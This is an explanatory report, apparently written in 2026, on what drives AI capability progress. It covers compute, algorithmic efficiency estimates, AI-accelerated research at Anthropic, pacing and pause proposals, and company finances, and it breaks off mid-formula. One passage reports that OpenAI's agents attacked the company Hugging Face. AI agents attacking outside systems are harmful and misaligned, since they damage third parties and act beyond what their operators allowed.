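# What drives AI progress, and how far warnings and policy advocacy affect it

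## The inputs to AI progress and the reasons companies supply them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly during years of expert warnings and calls to slow down. In March 2024, the best model from Anthropic, a leading AI company, could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its models could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By then, watchdog groups had spent years asking the industry to slow down for safety, the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

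Whether the warnings made any difference depends on what inputs AI progress requires, who pays for them and why, and where an outsider's advice could change any of this. *Capability progress* means improvement in what AI systems can do, as distinct from how widely people use them or how safely they behave. The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that build them.

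### How companies build a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it rather than writing its behaviour by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, divides this work into stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other data. The next and largest stage is pretraining, in which a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers track the outcome as *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. *Perplexity* is the exponential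 of this loss. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward good outputs, using people's judgements or automatic checks such as whether a mathematical answer is right. They then connect it to tools, filters and an interface, and release it or keep it for internal use. When in use, "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they have more computing power for those steps. Bengio and colleagues found that by early 2026, post-training and computing power at the time of use accounted for a growing part of models' improvement.

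### Compute, algorithms, data and labour

Bengio and colleagues name compute (computing power), algorithmic advances and data as the three inputs that drive the frontier. *Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the largest models. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives the same rate for language models since 2020. Companies also need *research compute*, the computing power they use to run experiments and develop models rather than to serve customers. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development.

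*Algorithmic progress* covers better methods or data that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Researchers combine the two quantities in one measure:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from algorithmic progress

If a company trains with five times the compute, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has risen fifteenfold. Estimates of how much each factor contributes to actual progress differ widely.

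The inputs are also harder to separate than they look in the formula. Bengio and colleagues treat data as a separate input. Epoch AI, in a newsletter essay on software progress, counts better data as part of the efficiency gain and suggests that most of the gain may come from it. It also cites evidence that a few important algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. If that holds, a company short of chips would have less compute and would also gain less from its algorithms.

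*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and it lets a company catch up cheaply. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities on 3% of the original training budget. A company cannot advance the frontier by distillation alone, since it needs the stronger model first.

Every stage of AI development uses skilled labour, and AI systems now do part of that work. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People still chose most of the problems and judged which results to trust. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but an outside evaluator, METR, provided better evidence of *AI-accelerated research* (research that goes faster because AI systems do part of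 the work). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on internal company data, and Anthropic redacted most of the crucial parts of that data. The assessment concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI caused most of the speed-up. In a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's researchers said that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

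Compute depends on chips, electricity, buildings and, above all, money. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so spending on a frontier training run has to grow about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI gives for training costs. The match is rough because the figures cover different periods. Still, cheaper chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale, and the rest comes from decisions to spend more.

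### Why anyone supplies the inputs

Compute and competition are compatible explanations of AI progress, because compute is an input to a model and competition is a reason to buy compute. The distinction matters for advocacy because a campaign can remove one motive without reducing the supply of inputs, if the remaining motives are sufficient.

Profit is the most obvious motive. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion that July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile of the company's chief executive. Most of that revenue came from businesses paying to build on Anthropic's models, so the company sells its models' capability more or less directly. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026.

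Rivalry strengthens the motive because, in a *race*, each developer gains by being first and so has reason to cut time spent on safety. Bengio and colleagues write that a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Governments can face the same trade-off with each other. Alberto recounts an example in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower capability progress, President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

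Some motives have little to do with winning. Amodei told Big Technology that as a boy he wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also gives a reason specific to AI, which is that authoritarian powers may get the technology if careful people abstain. He argues that a careful company should therefore build it, succeed commercially and get firms to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

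Critics have attacked that last motive from opposite sides. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to capture its regulators. The commentator Liron Shapira granted that the staff's concern was real but objected that a safety-minded company makes it look acceptable for anybody to build AI. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports both charges and judges the company's leaders sincere. But even a company founded out of sincere worry buys the same chips as any other and gives its rivals one more competitor to beat. Warnings about AI can therefore add to the supply of inputs by persuading worried people that they should build it themselves.

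### Where advice could enter

Chips and electricity are the inputs that policy can affect most tangibly. A government can refuse an export licence for chips, and a local council can refuse permission for a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so a refusal today mostly affects models a few years from now.

Law affects some stages of AI development more than others. Pretraining needs so much compute and data that rules on access to either affect it strongly, whereas data preparation and some kinds of fine-tuning depend more on labour costs and on rules for cross-border contracting. Bengio and colleagues note that legislation usually takes years while the best systems improve month to month, and that a law that applies above a threshold of training compute becomes less effective when developers use compute to run models instead of to train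 them. Law can also make restraint harder. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that Amodei's plan for rival companies to agree on limits needs an antitrust exemption from the US government.

Advice given inside a company only has to convince a few people. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to release, might help someone make biological weapons. He ordered more tests while the company was raising money. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was weaker than feared, and the company released it slightly late. This account comes from Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which follows Bloomberg's reporting.

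Investors decide how much compute a company can buy, and they can press for or against caution. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

Researchers have leverage because few people can do their work. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice, though the evidence for this is his own recollection. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is usually good but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in. If AI systems take over more of the research, researchers will presumably have less leverage.

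Public opinion can affect AI progress only indirectly, through voters, customers or recruits. Alberto thinks safety worries became mainstream in 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic. The American and Chinese governments still rejected a slowdown.

### What counts as influence

A warning can change how fast capabilities progress, which capabilities companies develop first, the safeguards around a model, or the date and terms of its release. People often misunderstand each other's arguments because they don't distinguish these effects. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet episode affected the model's release but not its capabilities. In 2025, several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make weapons, so the companies added safeguards and still released the models.

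Proposals about pace also differ. A *pause* means halting the training of more capable models, as an open letter demanded in 2023. *Pacing* means slowing capability progress, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A *waiting period* is a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and advocates the other two.

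*Counterfactual influence* is the difference between what happened after an action and what would have happened without it. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January to improve security and alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and human intentions). If safety advice caused the change, its counterfactual influence on the starting date was at least six weeks. But if the company could not have started before January anyway, the influence was zero, and an outsider would have observed the same January start. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date.

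So continued progress after a warning is weak evidence that the warning had no effect. If advocacy cut the growth of effective compute from twelvefold to tenfold a year, effective compute would still grow a thousandfold in three years, and any observer would say the advocates had failed. Without them it would have grown 1,728-fold. The delay would be a little under three months, though, so a real effect may also be a minor one. Timing can mislead as well. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* presents METR's finding of doubled speed alongside Amodei's appeal for a slower pace. But most of the acceleration came before the appeal, since METR's comparison covers the year to October and he published the appeal on 12 September 2026.

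Amodei's essay repeated much of what Coxon had said on resigning, which suggests influence from within but doesn't establish it. Amodei attributes his change of mind to the speed of progress since the middle of 2026 and to an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Both men may have reacted to the same events.

### Three hypotheses

Advice may have almost no effect on AI progress. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that physical constraints and economic incentives determine which technologies appear and roughly in what order. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. They say societies can forgo a technology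 that has good substitutes, but not one that brings quick and overwhelming advantages.

The three have a stake in the conclusion, since their company, Mechanize, works to automate the economy and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs, but their argument still deserves an answer on its merits. Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor is indispensable, but an input may still be. By their own estimate, the compute for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020 and OpenAI trained the model in 2022, which ties the date to the supply of chips. They also accept that resistance can delay a technology, and pacing requires only delay. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago disputes another part of the claim, arguing that people can choose which technologies to advance first even if they cannot stop technology as such.

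A second possibility is that advice affects progress only when it changes the supply of an input. Statements and open letters would then do nothing by themselves, while a chip embargo, a refused power connection or a withdrawn investment would slow progress. However, according to METR's assessment, Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so restricting one input may slow progress less than expected if AI labour makes up the difference.

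Or advice may work by persuading the people who build AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...", and on the societies that govern it. If so, warnings from colleagues, recruits and respected scientists should have more effect than pressure from strangers. In September 2026, Amodei's only firm commitment was to let outside evaluators in, and slowing down depended on others. By the end of November, his company had delayed a training run on its own. But he estimates that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that holds back for longer than that loses its lead to a rival, so persuading one company should change its safeguards and release dates more readily than the pace of the whole field.

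## Statistical studies of how much progress comes from computing power

If advocacy can slow AI progress only by changing the supply of an input, its effect depends on how much that input contributes. Several research groups have tried to measure how much training compute contributes, and their estimates range from a third of the difference between models to more than all of the improvement at the frontier. The estimates differ partly because the groups measure different things and partly because the data are poor.

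### How a decomposition works

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each factor's share of the growth can be calculated. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency grows threefold, training compute's share is log 5 / log 15, or 59%.

Training compute is the easier factor to measure. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total.

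Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they infer it from the scores, training compute and release dates of many models. If two models came out in the same month and the one with more compute scored higher, the difference suggests how much the extra compute helped. If two models used the same compute and the newer one scored higher, the difference suggests how much improved methods helped. A regression makes both comparisons across all the models at once, but it works only if enough of them differ in compute or release date but not both.

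### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this method to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and corrected them for guessing. Most of the models came from a public leaderboard for models with downloadable weights. The researchers counted six operations of training compute for every weight in the model and every token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. Their equation is

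log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The study used log-odds because a percentage score cannot rise above 100. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%, so a score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% about 1 and 88% about 2. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, relative to the first year of the sample. The developer effect measures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title. The residual covers what is specific to one model.

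The coefficient means that ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. The best model from the first year of the sample, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best from the last nine months, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. In log-odds, that is a rise of about 2.5, from −0.84 to 1.70. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models. The logarithm of 5,000 is 3.7, so the growth in compute should add 3.7 × 0.789, or about 2.9. Shared algorithmic progress was worth as much as multiplying compute by 7.5. The logarithm of 7.5 is 0.875, so this progress should add about 0.7.

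The two gains add up to 3.6, which would have raised Llama 2's score to about 94%. This simple version overestimates GPT-4.5's score because it leaves out developer and model effects. The full decomposition adds 0.3 for OpenAI's advantage over Meta and subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 made poorer use of its compute, relative to other OpenAI models, than Llama 2 did relative to other Meta models. The four terms together bring the total back to about 2.5.

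Compute alone therefore accounts for more than the whole observed gain. The paper's headline figure, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation, which splits each top model's score into components. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The researchers calculated this with Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Among ten major developers, the figure is 45%. These percentages are compatible because the reasons GPT-4.5 beats Llama 2 may differ from the reasons one small model beats another.

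Developers differ in how efficiently they use compute. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses its compute 41 times as well as one at the 10th. They suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as causes. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the spread is 186-fold, and shared progress brings an 11-fold gain instead of a 7.5-fold one.

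The regression's evidence is too weak to show whether the frontier companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use compute better than small developers do, because their estimated advantages are only slightly larger than the standard errors. Microsoft's advantage may come partly from other models. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of efficiency gained from synthetic data, which larger models often generate, and the usual way of counting compute leaves out what the larger model used.

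### How far the frontier result depends on the sample

The 5,000-fold growth in compute between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 is much faster than the frontier's usual pace of fivefold a year, which would give only about thirteenfold growth over those 19 months. Llama 2 was a low starting point, since OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, four months earlier. With thirteenfold growth and the same coefficient, compute would add 0.9 to the log-odds and shared progress would add 0.7. Compute would then account for 56% of their combined effect, compared with 81% in the worked example.

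The end point is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute and Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. When Mertens and colleagues excluded every model whose compute figure came from that website, DeepSeek-V3 became the best late model and the estimated growth in compute fell to about 80-fold. Compute still contributed the most, at 1.5 compared with 0.7 for shared progress, but its lead shrank from 2.2 to 0.8.

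The coefficients also change with the sample. For the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, and the period effect is slightly bigger than in the full sample. Under the researchers' conversion formula, shared progress then amounts to a gain of about 51-fold. This sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but its models are the most like those at the frontier, and better methods count for more among them than in the full sample.

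Oddly, nearly all the shared progress in the regression appears between the first and second periods, and the effect for the last period is no higher than for the middle one. Methods probably did not stop improving in the middle of 2024, so the period effect may partly reflect a change in which models joined the leaderboard.

Compute is still the largest single factor in most versions of the analysis, and that result held when the researchers tried different time periods and transformations of the score. But the 80 to 90% figure describes two particular models and is probably too high for normal yearly progress at the frontier.

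### The earlier standard estimate

Before this study, most writers relied on Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted standard collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation for how prediction error falls as models grow:

loss = A / (model size)^α + B / (training data)^β

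They then let "effective" model size and "effective" data grow exponentially with the calendar year, even if actual size and data stay the same. Their measure of algorithmic progress is the rate of that growth. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

This rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. In a Shapley analysis of particular pairs of models, compute contributed 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms contributed 5 to 40%.

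Ho and colleagues cautioned that they had observed no saving close to 22,000-fold between any two models. They also warned that developers tend to introduce better algorithms and larger training runs together, which makes the two contributions hard to separate.

Parker Whitfill objected that the model assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If better developers also train larger models, the regression may attribute gains from their methods to compute, or the reverse. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The regression on 809 models partly addresses this by including developer effects, but each company has only one fixed effect, so they do not account for a company that improved during the sample.

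### Methods that pay off only with more compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether individual innovations could account for a 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models with and without various innovations and measured how much compute each one saved, which in most cases was less than half. Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. With published estimates for untested improvements included, the total for small models was still below 100-fold.

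They argue that most of the missing gain comes from innovations that grow more valuable with scale. The main one is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. They trained both designs at a range of sizes. As compute grew, the loss that training can still remove fell faster for transformers (in proportion to compute to the power −0.093) than for LSTMs (compute to the power −0.067).

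Because of this small difference, the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C is proportional to C raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as C to the power 0.39, or about two and a half times for every tenfold increase in C. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one.

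The other innovation is a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs but more in large ones.

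Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to the compute available in 2023. They attributed a 352-fold gain to the transformer, 3.7-fold to the corrected recipe and 2.6-fold to everything else, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times this total, and better data and untested innovations might explain the difference. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the corrected recipe, make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain.

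The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and the total is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues reported a 6,930-fold total in their conference abstract and later halved it. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while still matching the losses measured at small scale, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every variant, so that finding is more robust than the total itself. The team did not test better training data.

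Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. If developers stopped inventing and only trained larger and larger transformers of a recent type, the models' efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. Some of the progress that Ho and colleagues attributed to new ideas may therefore have come from applying one idea from 2017, the transformer, at larger scales, which required buying more compute.

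An earlier paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), divided innovations in the same way. It reviewed seven well-known innovations and classed four, including the transformer, as compute-dependent. It estimated the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold. The compute-independent innovations gave smaller gains, about 1.7-fold for two of them.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model learn less efficiently and had almost no net effect on the larger one. Three compute-independent methods together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one, so the label "independent" may be too strong. They conclude that restrictions on chips would slow progress in language models but not stop it, because some improvements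 work at any scale.

The question that matters for policy is how much a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, works out an example from Gundlach and colleagues' projections. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had been held at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of that slower progress would have come from the transformer. On these figures, a cap on training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than older estimates implied. Forethought expects that a government that let compute grow but tried to suppress new algorithms would fail, because larger training runs make good algorithms easier to notice.

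### The dispute over faster rates

Several recent estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher than one halving every eight months. Many of them come from picking a score, finding the model that first reached it, and then looking for later models that reached it with less compute. This method measures how fast a capability spreads to developers with smaller budgets. It is a weaker guide to how fast the frontier advances, because developers who are catching up can learn from the leader's published methods and train on the leader's outputs.

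Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold during their sample, or about 8,000-fold with small developers included. Secret sauce and shared progress contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction.

A few models can determine the result of this method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, compares GPT-5 with Grok 4, a model of similar ability. GPT-5 came out about a month later and used about a fifth of the compute. If that gain repeated every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. The more obvious explanation is that Grok 4 was inefficient. The choice of accuracy threshold can matter as much. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a halving time of 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% and 0.67 months for 88%.

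Ho's survey for Epoch AI found that published estimates, including their error ranges, run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The table shows the share of progress that would come from compute under several central estimates if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The shares are calculated with the formula at the start of this section, and the yearly rate for Mertens and colleagues is converted from their 7.5-fold gain over about 20 months.

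| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 2.7-fold | 62% |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | 3.5-fold | 56% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 47% |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 41% |

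The share would be 70% at one end of Ho's interval and 29% at the other. Compute accounts for a large part of the growth at every rate in the table, but whether it accounts for more than half depends on the estimate used.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose author says they have no experience training language models, argues that algorithms proper have improved slowly. It estimates that, apart from the transformer and the corrected recipe, the core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It attributes much of the rest to better data, distillation or double counting. For example, a company that buys more chips may struggle to keep them all busy until its engineers write software that restores the old rate of use. If the company counts the software as algorithmic progress and the chips as compute growth, it counts the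 same gain twice.

The essay tests this view on a small model called nanochat, which matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the cost. A plausible breakdown of this reduction is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from engineering. These figures are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show that costs can fall dramatically without dramatic new algorithms.

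Ho also thinks better data explain much of the gain, but he doubts that either data or scale dependence alone explains it. If he is right about data, companies would still have a large source of progress under a limit on compute, because they could keep paying experts to write training material and using existing models to generate more of it.

The disagreement affects forecasts of AI-accelerated research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that do research could make progress accelerate indefinitely with no additional chips or people. This happened in 49% of his simulations. It happened in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together. His model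 leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so scale-dependent algorithms could make the acceleration less likely than he estimates.

### What the data leave out

Compute and ideas have grown together, so regressions on past models cannot reliably estimate how much progress either would have produced alone. Experiments such as those of Gundlach and colleagues can separate their effects, but so far only in models far smaller than those at the frontier.

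Benchmark scores also become harder to interpret as they approach the maximum. GPT-4.5 had already reached 84.6% on MMLU-Pro, and near the maximum a few hard questions carry great weight. In log-odds, a rise from 85% to 90% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 61%. Developers may also train for the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

Mertens and colleagues' main sample ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models, because the data don't include the extra compute these models use when they run. When the researchers added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become central. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.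 Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Company data from 2026, such as OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss and METR's findings at Anthropic, suggest that progress has sped up for reasons other than larger training runs.

Finally, the studies count the compute used to train models but not the compute used for research. A company may run thousands of experiments to find one better algorithm, and the regression will attribute the whole gain to the algorithm. Some of those experiments have to be large. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. In this respect, the studies understate how much progress depends on computing power, because a shortage of chips would limit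 a company's experiments as well as its training runs.

### Why companies bought the compute

Advocacy, like profit or rivalry, influences the decision to buy compute. Even if compute explains 80% of frontier progress, advocacy could therefore account for more than the remaining 20%. The coefficient of 0.789 would be the same whether OpenAI had bought its chips to please investors, to beat Google or to keep less responsible people from controlling the technology.

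The share of variance a factor explains also depends on how much that factor varied. If governments had frozen training compute in 2022, every later improvement would have come from something else, and a regression would have attributed no progress over time to compute. Yet compute would have mattered just as much, and the freeze would have been the main event of the period. The data include only models that companies trained and released, so they omit any model that someone persuaded a company not to train.

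The statistics show that a successful campaign would have the most effect by cutting the growth of training compute, which would slow the frontier directly and probably shrink the returns on algorithms as well. Chip supply may slow that growth somewhat anyway. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half the growth factor for frontier training runs, so the largest runs cannot keep growing this fast indefinitely by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Whether anyone could persuade companies to buy less depends on the companies' motives. Their spending decisions are better evidence on this question than the statistics, and so are cases such as China's compute shortage, where outsiders restricted the supply.

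## Company records of spending, computing power and faster research

In 2026, AI companies needed so much money for compute that they had to show investors how they were spending it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. By the autumn, Meta was aiming to raise up to $95 billion in its largest ever sale of shares. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. Google and Meta are very profitable, so their plans to raise money from investors suggest AI spending has outgrown what their existing businesses can easily cover.

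### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 is the clearest record so far of how a frontier company pays for its models. The figures below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* and, for full-year 2025, Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
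|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $7.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | over $8 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | $2.01 | $1.59 | $0.55 |

Anthropic's spending on compute nearly quadrupled in a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold yearly growth in frontier training costs. Its revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic needed investors' money to pay for its compute in 2025, but by the second quarter of 2026 its customers paid enough to cover all its running costs and leave an operating profit of almost $1 billion.

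The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from accounting effects, such as the treatment of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. When the company's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has spent so far. A Reuters report in Business Standard on an early version of the filing puts its obligations for cloud services, computing and infrastructure at $518 billion. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and the company's funds at $131 billion. Together with the $81 billion from its flotation in November, those funds would cover only about two-fifths of the smaller sum. At the rate of the first half of 2026, $518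 billion would pay for 29 years of compute, so the contracts make sense only if the company expects its revenue and its use of compute to keep multiplying. The contracts also make restraint expensive, because Anthropic will owe the money even if someone persuades it to train less, unless it can cancel them or resell the capacity.

Revenue pays for compute, compute makes better models possible, and better models bring in more revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. He calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But growth can slow, as it did at Anthropic, where revenue rose about two and a half times between the first and second quarters of 2026 but only 45% between the second and third.

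Investors' expectations can change even faster. In the autumn, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within about a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances to them. AI shares were falling worldwide at the time because investors doubted that data centres and chips would earn returns quickly enough. A lasting loss of confidence would slow growth in computing power, but these investors were worried about profits, not safety.

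Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it. Amazon and Google also own stakes in the company. If one of the three refused to supply Anthropic, it would weaken a rival but lose a large customer, and Amazon or Google would also damage its own investment.

### How companies divide their compute

Anthropic's $8.95 billion covers both training new models and running existing ones for customers. How a company divides this spending affects the pace of progress, but measured figures are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states only that most of the compute budget goes to research and development.

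OpenAI has published one measured figure about the use of compute within research. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But a share cannot exceed 100%, so this one must have been 1% or less at the start of the year, and it may still have been modest in July. Heavier use also doesn't show how much the research gained from it.

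For the full division, there are only illustrations. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model, splits a company's compute into a share *i* for customers, a share *x* for capability research and a share *s* for safety research:

i + x + s = 1

rate of capability progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

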